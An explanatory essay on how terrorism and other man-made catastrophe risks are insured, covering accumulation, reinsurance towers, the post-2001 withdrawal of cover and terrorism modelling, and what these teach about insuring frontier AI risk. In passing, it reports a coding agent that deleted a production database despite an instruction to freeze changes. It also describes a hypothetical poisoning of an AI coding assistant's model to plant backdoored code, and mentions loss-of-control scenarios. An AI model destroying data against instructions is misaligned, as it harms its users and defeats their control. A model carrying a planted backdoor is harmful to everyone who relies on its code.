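# What terrorism and other man-made catastrophe insurance teaches about insuring AI risk

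## How insurers and reinsurers carry catastrophe risk

Man-made catastrophe insurance covers very large losses that people cause, deliberately or by accident, including those from terrorist attacks, airline disasters, nuclear accidents and computer attacks that spread across many companies. Insurers have many years of weather records for hurricanes, but large man-made losses are rare, and terrorists change their targets and methods in response to defences, so past attacks are a poor guide to future ones.

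The terrorism insurance market took its present shape after September 11, 2001. Webel (2025), in *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, puts the insured losses from that day's attacks at about $60 billion in current dollars. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, then withdrew from terrorism risk, and several governments set up backstops, which are public commitments to pay part of the losses above the amount private insurers cover. A related question is whether private insurers will cover frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their systems could contribute to very large losses, and the loss record is only a few years long.

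### What a premium pays for

A policyholder pays a known premium now, and in return the insurer takes on an uncertain later loss. *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (Webel, 2022) describes the business as a pool. In any period, claims have to stay below current premiums plus what the insurer has kept and invested from earlier premiums. The insurer therefore needs a good estimate of how often losses happen and how large they are.

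Open Actuarial Texts' *Premium Foundations* gives the basic identity:

Premium = expected loss + expenses + underwriting profit

An insurance premium covers expected loss, expenses such as sales commissions, salaries and buildings, and underwriting profit. Expected loss is probability times size, so a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million has an expected loss of $10,000. Underwriting profit can include the cost of capital, which is the return investors require for backing the insurer's promise to pay. This part matters most for catastrophe cover. Actuaries call the charge for capital and uncertainty the risk load. *Premium Foundations* treats the risk load as a residual, but it can be several times the expected loss.

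Insurers need a risk load because they dislike volatile results as much as their customers do. *Risk Loads for Insurers* (1990), a Casualty Actuarial Society paper, lists three responses to a large risk: decline it, buy reinsurance, or charge more.

### Why pooling works, and when it fails

A hypothetical insurer has 10,000 policies. Each has a 1% chance of a loss in any year and pays $1 million if one happens. The insurer expects 100 claims a year, totaling $100 million.

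Suppose first that the losses are independent, like fires in distant towns. The standard deviation of the number of claims is the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 10, so bad years are only a little worse than average ones. Even the worst year in 200, a common standard in insurance regulation, brings about 127 claims, compared with an average of 100. The company could cover that year's claims with roughly $27 million of capital on top of the expected losses.

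Now suppose that one event, with the same 1% yearly chance, would cause a loss on all 10,000 policies. Each policyholder's risk is unchanged, and the expected loss is still $100 million. But each year the insurer now has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. To survive a $10 billion loss, it needs $9.9 billion of capital beyond the expected loss. The table shows the premium in both cases, assuming that expenses are $3,000 a policy and that investors want 8% a year for putting their capital at risk.

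| | Independent losses | One common event |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, all policies | $100 million | $100 million |
| Standard deviation | $10 million | $995 million |
| One-in-200-year loss | about $127 million | $10 billion |
| Capital above expected loss | about $27 million | $9.9 billion |
| Expected loss per policy | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Expenses per policy | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Risk load per policy | about $216 | $79,200 |
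| Premium per policy | about $13,200 | $92,200 |

Few people would pay $92,200 for a 1% chance of collecting $1 million. Selling more policies makes each one cheaper to support only if losses are independent. Four times as many policies then need only about twice the capital, but they need four times the capital if a common event can hit them all. Uncertainty about the odds raises the price of capital further, according to *Addressing Growing Protection Gaps through Better Public-Private Insurance Programmes* (Schernberg, 2026), a report for the Geneva Association, an insurers' body. Cover then becomes expensive, or insurers stop offering it and use their capital elsewhere.

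Looking at a single probability level can also miss the danger. If the common event had a yearly chance of 0.4% instead of 1%, the one-in-200-year loss would be zero, because there would be no claims in 249 years out of 250, yet the event would still ruin the company. So insurers also estimate what a specified event would cost them, however unlikely it seems. An estimate of the largest loss, whether from a stated event or at a stated low probability, is called a probable maximum loss.

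Most real portfolios mix the two patterns. The reinsurer Gen Re gives the example of an insurer with 10,000 cyber policies, each with a $2 million limit, and $150 million in yearly premiums. About 2% of the policyholders suffer a contained incident each year, at an average cost of $250,000, so ordinary losses come to $50 million. But 4,000 of the policyholders use the same AI coding assistant. If someone poisoned the assistant's model so that it recommended code with a hidden backdoor, an attacker could cause losses at all 4,000 at once. The insurer could then owe up to $8 billion, more than 50 years of premiums. Gen Re does not estimate the expected loss from this event, because no insurer has a historical record from which to estimate its probability.

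Insurers call this problem accumulation. Many policies are exposed to one cause of loss, so claims arrive together. An insurer of buildings can look for accumulation on a map, but an insurer of software users has to know which suppliers its customers share. Gen Re concedes that a limit calculated from a list of those suppliers doesn't account for any that the list omits.

### Towers, reinsurance and catastrophe bonds

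Large risks rarely sit with one company. Insurers divide the cover into layers, and the stack of layers is a tower. Each layer has an attachment point, the loss at which it starts to pay, and a limit, the most that it pays. For a loss *L*, an attachment point *A* and a limit *M*, the layer pays

min(*M*, max(0, *L* − *A*))

An insurer protects itself with the same arrangement, called excess-of-loss reinsurance. Suppose it buys $400 million of reinsurance for losses above $100 million. If a storm costs it $350 million, it bears the first $100 million and the reinsurer pays the other $250 million. If the storm costs $700 million, the reinsurer pays its full $400 million and the insurer bears $300 million, made up of the first $100 million and the last $200 million. The main alternative is a quota share, in which the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of both premiums and losses. Quota shares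 are the usual form for cyber risk, though many cap the reinsurer's losses at around 300% of the premium it receives, according to Gen Re.

Reinsurers can carry catastrophe risk because they cover unrelated events, such as a Florida hurricane and a Japanese earthquake. The hurricane still causes many correlated losses for a Florida insurer, but for the reinsurer it is one risk in a wider pool. Pooling helps less against an event that could strike everywhere at once, as a fault in widely used software might.

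Webel reports that reinsurance capital was $650 billion in 2025, and that American property and casualty insurers held $1.08 trillion more in assets than in liabilities at the end of 2024. That surplus backs every property and casualty policy in the country, so only part of it could go to one disaster.

Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the industry. An insurer or reinsurer sponsors the bond, and investors pay the principal into a trust. The investors earn above-market interest, but if a defined disaster happens, they lose some or all of the principal, which goes to pay claims. Artemis (2026), a publication that tracks this market, lists deals for April 2026 that include $120 million of cover against named storms for a Florida insurer and $100 million against earthquakes for the Japanese cooperative Zenkyoren. By Artemis's count, the market had grown to almost $65.6 billion by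 the end of June 2026.

The trust ensures the money will be there, but it also makes the cover expensive. Each dollar of cover ties up a dollar of cash, whereas a reinsurer can back many unrelated promises with the same capital. Prices depend on investor demand as well as on the hazard. AM Best, a rating agency for insurers, found that the average spread on new bonds fell by 0.96 percentage points in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, while their expected loss rose by 0.30 points (Risk & Insurance, *CAT Bond Issuance Hits Record High As Reinsurance Capital Floods Market*, 2026). AM Best attributes this to investors having plenty of money to place.

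Insurers have to keep some risk out of their portfolios. In a monograph dated June 2001, three months before the September 11 attacks, the American Academy of Actuaries (2001) described how insurers usually cut their exposure wherever it exceeds their capacity and pass more of it to reinsurers or the capital markets.

### Property, liability and the wording of policies

Property cover pays for the policyholder's own loss, such as a burnt warehouse or the income lost while it is rebuilt. Liability cover pays people whom the policyholder harms, along with the cost of defending the lawsuit. One incident can involve both. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database after it was told to freeze all changes. The database's owner could claim for its own loss under a first-party policy, a wider category that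 includes property cover. If the owner sued the agent's developer and won, the developer's liability insurer would pay.

After a catastrophe, a property insurer mainly needs to confirm the damage, but a liability insurer pays only if its policyholder is legally responsible, which can take years to settle. A court ruling that widens liability can also create accumulation on its own, by raising the expected claims on thousands of policies. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for a company that sells AI cover, write that the American liability market came close to collapse in the 1980s, partly because legal doctrine shifted in ways that insurers had not predicted.

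Policy wording determines which losses an insurer covers and how much it pays. An exclusion removes a stated kind of loss from cover, while a sub-limit caps the payout for it. In Gen Re's example, a sub-limit of $100,000 per policy for losses from a shared software source would reduce the worst case from $8 billion to $400 million. The cap works even if the insurer doesn't know how likely the event is, but policyholders would bear any losses above $100,000 themselves.

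Silent cover arises when a policy neither names nor excludes a risk, so the insurer may owe claims for which it never charged. Terrorism was a nearly pure example before September 2001, when commercial policies typically covered it like any other peril, at no extra cost. Many older policies similarly neither name nor exclude AI risk, though some insurers have begun to exclude it. Exclusion can leave policyholders with limited cover, as it has for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological losses. Webel notes that most American commercial policies, apart from workers' compensation, contain exclusions that would probably limit cover for these losses, and the Geneva Association attributes private insurers' reluctance to cover them to the potential for accumulation.

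### What makes a risk insurable

Webel cites a textbook list of four conditions for an insurable risk. There should be enough policyholders to make losses reasonably predictable. Losses should also be definite and measurable, they should be accidental, and they should be unlikely to strike a large share of policyholders at the same time.

Terrorism fails the first condition, predictability, because attacks are few and governments keep much of what they know about threats secret. The losses can generally be measured, since a destroyed building has a repair bill. Terrorism also seems to meet the third condition, that losses be accidental, because an office owner who did not arrange a bombing suffers it as accidentally as a fire. Webel thinks it probably fails this condition, because attackers choose their targets and keep changing their means. But burglars choose their targets too, and burglary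 insurance works well because there are enough burglaries to count. Deliberate attackers are a problem mostly because they make losses harder to predict. Whether terrorism meets the fourth condition depends largely on insurers, who can avoid covering too many buildings in one district, though cover then becomes hardest to find where an attack seems most likely.

The requirement that losses be accidental also guards against moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when one will not bear the full loss. The standard remedy is a deductible, which makes the policyholder pay the first part of each claim. Insurers can also inspect customers or make cover conditional on precautions. All of this assumes that insurers can tell careful customers from careless ones. The Geneva Association (2026) doubts that they can do so easily for generative AI, because AI systems often rely on proprietary code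 and data. It also warns of adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy. In its survey, businesses that had suffered severe AI failures showed more demand for insurance. This is consistent with adverse selection, but these businesses may simply have learned the value of cover from their losses.

Four kinds of harm from frontier AI matter to insurers. The first is misuse, where a person uses a model to attack computer networks or to help make a biological weapon. Like terrorism, it involves an adversary. The second is a large unintended accident, such as a system failing while it runs part of a power grid or a hospital. Accidents confined to one site look most like the risks that insurers already carry. The third is a failure shared by many users of one model, which is a very clear case of accumulation. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google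 account for over 80% of the business market, so a single defect could affect a great many policyholders. The fourth is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Some experts warn that this could end in human extinction, which cannot be insured because nobody would be left to make or pay a claim. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to provide limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and virtually none above that.

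## Why terrorism cover was withdrawn after September 2001

Before September 2001, most American insurers assumed, openly or tacitly, that the chance of a catastrophic attack on American soil was essentially zero, according to Hubbard and Deal's *The Economic Effects of Federal Participation in Terrorism Risk* (2004). They had little reason to think hard about terrorism, since the costliest earlier attack in the country, the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center's garage, had led to only $725 million in property claims. Businesses still had "silent" cover, meaning that their policies covered terrorism without naming it. GAO, Congress's audit agency, called this cover a normal feature of insurance contracts in *Terrorism Insurance* (2001).

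### What the attacks cost insurers

Reinsurers reimbursed about two-thirds of the insured loss, which the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) puts at about $59 billion in 2024 dollars. Hubbard and Deal break the loss down by type of policy, using an estimate of $32.5 billion in the prices of the time, which is roughly the same after inflation. Business interruption cover, which replaces the income a company loses while it cannot operate, cost $11.0 billion, more than the $9.6 billion for damaged property. Liability claims came to $7.5 billion, and workers' compensation, which pays for deaths and injuries at work, to $1.8 billion. The other $2.5 billion included life insurance and the four aircraft, which made up about 1% of the total in an earlier estimate.

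This spread made accumulation harder to see in advance. An insurer that had limited the number of buildings it covered in lower Manhattan could still owe claims on its policies for employers, tenants and airlines. Reinsurers were even more exposed because they covered many of these insurers at once. According to Hubbard and Deal, Berkshire Hathaway, Lloyd's, Swiss Re and Munich Re had the largest net losses, at roughly $2 billion or more each, and all four operate mainly as reinsurers.

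Insurers could have contested some of these claims, since many policies excluded acts of war. Within weeks, industry leaders announced that they would not use those exclusions (Brown, Cummins and colleagues, 2004, *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance*). They also warned that they could not go on covering attacks of this size. Maurice Greenberg, who ran the insurer AIG, told reporters that "this is an industry with finite capital."

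### One occurrence or two

The largest dispute was over whether the attacks on the World Trade Center were one occurrence or two. The developer Larry Silverstein had leased the site in July 2001 and bought property insurance of about $3.55 billion per occurrence, shared among about two dozen insurers. Two aircraft hit the two towers about 17 minutes apart. The insurers owed at most $3.55 billion if this was one occurrence, and up to twice as much if it was two.

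Whether the attacks counted as one occurrence or two depended on the wording of each insurer's contract, and in September 2001 most of the insurers had signed only temporary agreements, not final policies. Some had agreed to a form that defined an occurrence as all losses from one cause or a series of similar causes, while others had worked from a form that didn't define the word. In 2003 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the attacks were plainly one occurrence under the first form, but that a jury would have to decide under the second. In 2004 one jury found that the first form bound most of the insurers before it, and another found that the attacks were two occurrences for nine others.

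Those verdicts raised the most that Silverstein could collect to roughly $4.6 billion, about $1 billion more than a single limit. The last insurers did not settle until May 2007. Although the attacks were televised, the insured loss took more than five years to establish because the parties had not agreed on how many times the policy limits applied. An insurer that doesn't know this cannot calculate its probable maximum loss.

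### How the cover disappeared

Reinsurers withdrew first because they could. American states regulate the wording of many commercial policies, but they treat reinsurance as a contract between sophisticated parties and leave its terms alone. A reinsurer that wanted to exclude terrorism only had to wait for the contract to expire, and most contracts expired at the start of January 2002. Hillman (2002), in *Terrorism Insurance*, testimony by a GAO director that February, reported that little of the reinsurance then on sale included terrorism. (Airlines lost cover sooner, when aviation insurers cancelled much of their war and terrorism liability cover at seven days' notice.)

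The withdrawal of reinsurance temporarily left primary insurers, which sell policies directly to businesses, more exposed to terrorism than they had been before the attacks. Their own policies came up for renewal throughout the year, and regulators told GAO that losing reinsurance was not generally a good enough reason to change a policy before it expired. Insurers also had to give customers 30 to 60 days' notice. An insurer could therefore spend up to a year carrying terrorism risk that it had previously passed to reinsurers.

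Insurers needed state regulators' permission to exclude terrorism. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for the industry, asked every state in October 2001 to approve an exclusion. Its first draft excluded terrorism losses of any size. Regulators objected, and the wording they eventually accepted applied only if an attack caused more than $25 million of damage or 50 serious casualties. Above either threshold, the insurer paid nothing, not even the first $25 million. The wording excluded nuclear, biological and chemical attacks regardless of size.

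Hillman explains that the $25 million figure came from regulators' worry that insurers without reinsurance would fail. They calculated that a loss of that size would threaten the solvency of 886 companies, about 44% of those selling commercial property and casualty insurance, if each had to bear it alone. The wording also counted related attacks within 72 hours, across most of North America, as one event, so a policyholder could lose cover for modest damage in one city because of an attack in another.

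By February 22, 2002, 45 states had approved the exclusion. The five that had not, California, Florida, Georgia, New York and Texas, accounted for more than 35% of the commercial market, but large buyers there often had policies exempt from the approval rules. State requirements preserved two kinds of cover almost everywhere they had existed. Nearly all states required workers' compensation to cover injuries whatever their cause, and about 30 required property insurers to cover fire whatever its cause. The fire requirement was important because fire had caused a substantial part of the damage at the World Trade Center.

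### What borrowers and builders could buy

The exclusions soon caused problems for owners of mortgaged commercial buildings. A commercial mortgage usually requires the borrower to insure the building against all risks, so once an insurer excluded terrorism, the borrower could be in breach of the loan even if they had made every payment.

Hillman's testimony describes a developer with more than a hundred buildings in East Coast states and over 30 lenders, all of whom required terrorism cover. The developer had been paying $1 million a year for $300 million of cover per property, including terrorism. The renewal quote was $5 million with terrorism excluded. Only one company would quote for terrorism alone, and it offered at most $75 million, too little to replace any of the buildings. The owners of a Midwestern mall ended up in court after their lender bought terrorism cover for the building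 and billed them for it.

The table gives the prices in four of the cases.

| Buyer | Cover | Yearly premium | Premium as share of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwestern mall (bought by its lender) | $100 million | $750,000 | 0.75% |
| East Coast developer | $75 million | $1,125,000 | 1.5% |
| Prospective buyer of a major property | $300 million | $6 million | 2% |
| Midwestern airport owner (war and terrorism) | $50 million | $1 million | 2% |

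For comparison, the owner of another East Coast office building had been paying $60,000, or 0.075%, for $80 million of cover against all the usual risks, including terrorism. A 2% premium would equal the expected loss only if attacks used up the whole limit once every 50 years on average. Insurers may have expected attacks to do so less often, since most of the premium for a rare and very large loss can be risk load. The prospective buyer had budgeted $750,000 for all of the building's insurance, and the purchase fell through.

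Businesses chose to tell GAO about these cases, mostly anonymously, and GAO could not check each one. A disproportionate share came from owners of large buildings in big cities. Hillman found that businesses with little apparent exposure to terrorism had much less trouble.

### Competing explanations for the withdrawal

An insurer that has just paid a huge claim has less capital to back new policies. In *The Market for Catastrophe Risk*, a study of hurricane and earthquake reinsurance, Froot (1999) argues that this capital is slow and expensive to replace, so reinsurers sell less cover and charge more for it until they recover. After Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, the ratio of premiums to Froot's estimates of expected loss rose sharply and took six years to start falling.

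Reinsurance prices may have risen after Hurricane Andrew because reinsurers were short of capital, or because they learned from it that hurricanes were more dangerous than they had thought. Froot proposes separating the two explanations by looking at the price of earthquake cover. A Florida hurricane reveals nothing about earthquakes in California, so if reinsurers had only revised their view of hurricanes, the price of earthquake cover should not have changed. A capital shortage should have raised the price of both. In the data, prices rose most, and purchases fell most, for insurers with the greatest exposure to hurricanes and to the Southeast. Froot takes the combination of higher prices and smaller purchases as evidence of a capital shortage. But reinsurers who had revised their view of hurricanes would also have raised prices more for hurricane-exposed insurers, so the result is less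 decisive than the test was designed to be. Froot also takes seriously the possibility that established reinsurers had enough market power to keep prices high, and so had little reason to raise more capital.

The capital insurers lost in 2001 helps explain why the East Coast developer's ordinary cover became five times as expensive, although commercial premiums had already been rising before the attacks. It does less to explain why insurers singled out terrorism, since Hillman notes that they kept selling other commercial cover at higher prices. An insurer rationing its capital might well drop the cover that ties up the most capital per dollar of premium, but it would also need a reason to think that this was terrorism cover.

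*Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets and Uninsurable Risks* (Jaffee and Russell, 1997) argues that an insurer's managers may prefer not to hold enough capital to cover a very large loss, even when customers would pay for the cover. The capital has to be liquid, and the insurer will probably not need it for decades. Accounting rules do not let the insurer set up a reserve for a disaster that hasn't happened yet, and the tax system gives it no incentive to save for one. Managers also fear that holding so much cash will attract a takeover.

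This argument implies that catastrophe cover will always be limited, but it doesn't by itself explain a sudden withdrawal, because the accounting and tax obstacles were the same in August 2001 as in January 2002. The insurers' beliefs had changed. Before the attacks, they assumed that the probability of a catastrophic attack was zero, so they saw no need to hold capital against one. Once they recognized the risk, they faced the full cost that Jaffee and Russell describe.

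The argument also has to account for hurricanes and earthquakes, because insuring them requires large amounts of idle capital too. Brown and colleagues point out that the private market for natural disasters did not collapse after Hurricane Andrew or the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California. Prices rose, new capital arrived, and insurers learned to use computer models of storms and earthquakes. For the most part, customers could still buy cover.

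The remaining explanation is that insurers avoid risks whose probabilities they do not know, even at prices that might turn out to be generous. Insurers themselves gave this reason, telling GAO in October 2001 that they did not know how much to charge. Hubbard, then chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told Congress the same month that insurers can price a well-defined risk efficiently but struggle when they are truly uncertain how often attacks will happen. Underwriters in experiments also ask for more money when a probability is vague, which supports this explanation.

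Unlike the two capital explanations, this one predicts that insurers would exclude terrorism in particular, as they did. It also fits the way they treated different customers, since a small business far from any likely target poses little danger even if the overall frequency of attacks is unknown. But insurers called terrorism unpriceable while asking Congress for a federal backstop, so they had an interest in making the problem sound insoluble. They did quote prices for some buildings, as the table shows, though those customers got few quotes and low limits.

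Marine war insurance is a useful check because its insurers can react quickly. Ordinary ship policies exclude war, so shipowners buy war cover separately, and the insurer can usually cancel it at short notice and propose new terms. As war with Iran spread to the Gulf in early 2026, marine insurers gave notice of cancellation within days and offered cover again at higher prices. They could hardly have used up their capital by then, so the more plausible explanation is that they changed their view of the danger. Short notice also makes it easier for insurers to stay in the market, because one that sets its price too low can correct it on the next voyage. An American property insurer in January 2002 had to choose a price for the whole year.

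Uncertainty about the probabilities therefore seems to best explain which cover insurers dropped, and the two capital problems help explain why so few companies stepped in to sell it. Brown and colleagues similarly attribute the withdrawal to both uncertainty about attacks and the potential size of the losses relative to the industry's capital. They also report that some terrorism cover was returning before the government acted.

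### Did the missing cover harm the economy?

Supporters of a federal backstop argued that the lack of terrorism cover was holding back construction. In October 2002 President Bush said that more than $15.5 billion of building projects were held up because they could not get insurance. The figure came from a survey by the Real Estate Roundtable, an industry group that was campaigning for the backstop. Such a survey can show that developers blamed insurance for their delays, but 2002 was a weak year for office building, and some of the projects might have stalled anyway. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002.

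Hubbard estimated in November 2001 that inadequate terrorism insurance might lower American GDP by 0.3% in 2002, or about $31.5 billion. Hubbard and Deal later modeled what would happen if the Act expired at the end of 2005. They forecast that, without another major attack, GDP might be $53 billion lower within three years and the economy might have about 326,000 fewer jobs. In their model, more expensive insurance raises the cost of doing business and lowers the value of commercial property, which discourages investment. The simulated result depends on how much more businesses would have to pay for insurance. Insurance and financial trade associations funded the work. Congress extended the Act in 2005, so the forecast could not be tested against what actually happened.

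Brown and colleagues used stock prices to test whether the lack of terrorism cover was harming businesses. They picked 13 dates between October 2001 and November 2002 when news changed the odds of a federal backstop, and measured how far share prices in the affected industries departed from what the overall market's movement would predict. If the lack of cover was hurting banks and property companies, their shares should have risen when a backstop became more likely.

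Shares in real estate investment trusts, which are companies that own portfolios of property, lost value around the Senate's final vote on the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. Bank shares also lost value over the longer periods studied. Shares in both had risen when negotiations over the legislation collapsed in December 2001. Property and casualty insurers' shares lost 2.95% in the 11 trading days centered on the final vote. Construction companies' shares showed no significant reaction, though the sample contained fewer than 30 companies.

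Brown and colleagues offer several reasons why investors might have disliked the Act. It took away insurers' freedom to refuse terrorism cover. Its free federal reinsurance could also have kept private reinsurers from returning. And its limited program may have replaced a more generous rescue that investors expected after another attack.

The result calls for caution. Life insurers lost 4.68% over the same 11 days, although the Act barely affected them, and insurance brokers lost 5.03%, although it seemed likely to bring them more commissions. Brown and colleagues suggest that investors expected the Act to make insurance markets less efficient in general, but unrelated bad news for financial companies would produce the same pattern. The Senate vote and the President's signature were also only four trading days apart, so the falls measured around the two dates partly overlap. The result may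 also not apply to the buyer of a single New York tower, who, unlike a trust with dozens of properties, cannot absorb the loss of one building.

Construction figures give little support to the larger claims, such as the one in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* (Hemenway, 2026) that a lack of terrorism cover would have brought lending and construction to a standstill. Spending on new offices mostly fell from January 2001, before the attacks, to August 2003, well after the Act passed. Construction employment had stopped growing in early 2001 and did not rebound when the Act passed. The steep rise in commercial insurance prices began to ease in the third quarter of 2002, also before the Act. Some large urban deals did fail during the months when cover was scarcest, but nothing in these figures resembles a standstill. No other major attack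 occurred in those months, so the economy never faced the bankruptcies and loan defaults that Hillman feared if one struck uninsured businesses.

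## How insurers model attackers who choose their targets

Insurers told Congress in late 2001 that they did not know what to charge for terrorism cover. Within a year they could buy a computer model that gave them a figure. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter (2014) reports that AIR Worldwide, EQECAT and Risk Management Solutions (RMS), which already sold hurricane and earthquake models, released their first terrorism models in 2002.

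The general method comes from earthquake modelling. The modeller lists thousands of possible events, gives each a yearly probability and estimates what each would cost the insurer. But earthquake models have no equivalent of an attacker who can look at the defences before deciding where to strike.

### From an attack to an insured loss

In the RMS model, each scenario pairs one target with one type of attack. A 2007 analysis of border rules by RAND, an American research organisation, describes how RMS builds the probabilities for several thousand American targets. In simplified form:

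Yearly probability of a scenario = chance of any attack × share of attacks aimed at this target × share of those that use this weapon

Suppose there is a 20% chance of an attack each year, 1% of attacks would be aimed at a particular tower, and 5% of those would use a two-ton truck bomb. The chance of a truck bombing at the tower is then 1 in 10,000 each year. If the bombing would cost an insurer $2 billion, it adds $200,000 to the insurer's expected yearly loss. If attacks are really twice as likely, the expected loss on every policy in the country doubles, whereas an error in the tower's share of attacks mostly moves expected loss from one group of policyholders to another.

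AIR Worldwide (2002) used engineering to estimate physical damage. It worked with Weidlinger Associates, which had designed blast-resistant structures for the American military and calibrated its methods with field tests. AIR's engineers estimated how pressure, fire and impact would affect the target, and then how falling debris and projectiles would damage the buildings around it. Damage to surrounding buildings matters because the same company may insure several of them.

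RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), by Willis, Morral and colleagues, lists 37 types of attack in the RMS model. They range from a 600-pound bomb to a five-kiloton nuclear device, and include hijacked airliners, sabotage of chemical plants and releases of anthrax. For airborne poisons, RMS varied the wind speed, the height of the release and the stability of the atmosphere. It estimated casualties from databases of where people live and work and how they move, then sorted the injuries into the categories that workers' compensation insurers use.

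The last step, applying deductibles and limits, is arithmetic if everyone agrees on what the policy means. But the RMS model left out liability claims, which made up almost a quarter of the insured loss in 2001. It also left out government property and injuries to people who were not at work.

Even the engineering starts from a judgement about which attacks to include. RAND points out that the 37 types did not include suicide bombers or attacks on liquefied natural gas tankers. Omitting an attack has the same effect on the expected loss as giving it a probability of zero.

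Insurers can also assess their exposure without estimating attack probabilities. In an accumulation analysis, an insurer adds up everything it covers within a set distance of a likely target. In a deterministic analysis, it picks an attack, such as a five-ton bomb at a given address, and calculates the loss. An insurer can use either method to estimate a probable maximum loss and find where it has sold too many policies. It can't set a premium with these methods alone, because they don't produce an expected loss.

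### Where the probabilities come from

RMS got its attack probabilities through expert elicitation, a structured way of turning specialists' opinions into numbers. For the first model, it questioned senior American officials from a forum sponsored by the CIA, according to Insurance Journal (2002). By 2005 its sources included the defence publisher Jane's and specialists from RAND, the University of St Andrews and a research centre in Singapore, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Increased Terrorism Risk in U.S* (2005). RMS repeated the elicitation twice a year. The experts judged how likely an attack was, which targets terrorists would choose, which weapons they could obtain, and whether they would strike several places at once.

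RMS combined the answers into three outlooks for the coming year. They cover what it calls macroterrorism, meaning attacks that cause more than $1 billion in economic losses, more than 100 deaths or 500 injuries, or "massively symbolic damage". RAND reports the figures for 2004:

| Outlook | Chance of an al-Qaeda attack | Chance of an attack by other foreign groups | Chance of al-Qaeda using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
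|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard | 33% | 18% | 10% |
| Enhanced | 40% | 18% | 20% |

If the two sources of attack are independent, the chance of at least one large attack in the year is 33% in the reduced outlook, 45% in the standard one and 51% in the enhanced one. This range is narrow for a probability nobody can measure, and it could be much smaller than the disagreement among the experts, because each outlook already blends different beliefs.

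RAND cites economic forecasting research in which simple averages of several forecasts performed well, but warns that averaging can hide important differences of opinion. Averaging works best when forecasters make different mistakes. Terrorism specialists may make similar ones because they study the same few groups, often from the same sources. Large attacks are also too rare to show which specialists forecast well.

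### How attackers respond to defences

In *Advanced Techniques for Modeling Terrorism Risk*, John Major (2002) argued that intelligence and intent set terrorists apart from other sources of catastrophe. Guy Carpenter, where Major was a researcher, announced the paper with the comparison that a storm does not change course because someone has built a seawall (Insurance Journal, 2002). Major proposed borrowing game theory and search theory from wartime operations research. Game theory studies decisions where each side's best choice depends on what the other does, and search theory is the mathematics of finding something hidden, such as a submarine. Major thought that even a very simple model could help insurers, but only with access to people who understood terrorism.

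Gordon Woo, the mathematician who designed the RMS model, turned the idea into a formula for the choice of target. (He presented a related paper, "Insuring Against Al-Qaeda", at a National Bureau of Economic Research workshop in January 2003, with Major as the discussant.) Woo, in *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment* (2002), starts with experts who rank cities and types of target by their appeal to al-Qaeda. They consider symbolic value, name recognition in the Middle East, and the likely deaths and economic damage. Woo assumes that each step down the ranking divides a target's appeal, *U*, by a constant factor. For a city in tier *C* and a target of type *T*:

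log *U* = *k*₀ − *k*₁*C* − *k*₂*T*

Governments guard the most attractive targets heavily, so an extra guard there achieves less than one at a neglected site. Woo assumes that an extra unit of defence lowers an attack's chance of success by an amount proportional to *U*^(−λ), where λ is positive.

The attacker then randomises, so that the defender cannot gain by moving guards from one place to another. For this to hold, the last guard must prevent the same expected loss everywhere. That expected loss is proportional to the probability of attack, *P*, times the target's appeal, times the guard's effect. Setting *P* × *U* × *U*^(−λ) equal across all targets gives:

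*P* ∝ *U*^(λ − 1)

If λ is 1.5, a target with four times the appeal of another is only twice as likely to be attacked. Woo concludes that game theory shifts probability away from the most attractive targets, which tend to be well defended. But this depends on λ, because above 2 the formula concentrates attacks on the most attractive targets, and below 1 it makes the least attractive ones the most likely to be attacked. In practice, Woo uses data on past attacks to estimate how steeply the probability falls with rank, and expert judgement where data are lacking.

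Woo compares the result to the Gutenberg-Richter relation, a simple rule for how much rarer large earthquakes are than small ones. Seismologists can fit that rule to thousands of recorded earthquakes. Woo had far fewer attacks to work with, so the experts who rank the targets also strongly influence how much the ranking matters.

*Danger Zone*, a review from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, objects that many game-theoretic models assume both sides are rational and fully informed, whereas real attackers and defenders know little about each other. The review is also sceptical of the claim that probabilities are useless because attackers will deliberately do the unexpected, arguing that attackers would have to know which probabilities the analysts had assigned. But visible defences, such as guards, are enough to make attackers change targets even if they don't know those probabilities.

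### Protecting one of two towers

Suppose terrorists have a 10% chance each year of attempting an attack on one of two identical towers. An attempt has an 80% chance of succeeding, and a successful attack causes $1 billion of damage. Because the towers are identical, the attackers are equally likely to pick either. Each tower therefore has an expected loss of $40 million a year (10% × 50% × 80% × $1 billion).

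Earthquakes could produce the same expected loss. Suppose each tower has a 5% chance of a strong earthquake each year, and an 80% chance of $1 billion in damage if one occurs. In both cases, protecting a tower lowers the 80% to 40%. The table gives expected losses in millions of dollars a year.

| | Tower A | Tower B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither protected, earthquake or attack | 40 | 40 | 80 |
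| Only A protected, earthquake | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Only A protected, attack | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Both protected, earthquake or attack | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Strengthening tower A against earthquakes halves its expected loss and doesn't affect the neighbouring tower B. Protecting A against terrorists diverts all the attacks to B, so the total expected loss for the two towers doesn't change. An insurer that covered only A could give its owner a large discount for installing barriers, but one that covered both towers would have no reason to. The right price for A also depends on what B's owner has done, which A's insurer may not know.

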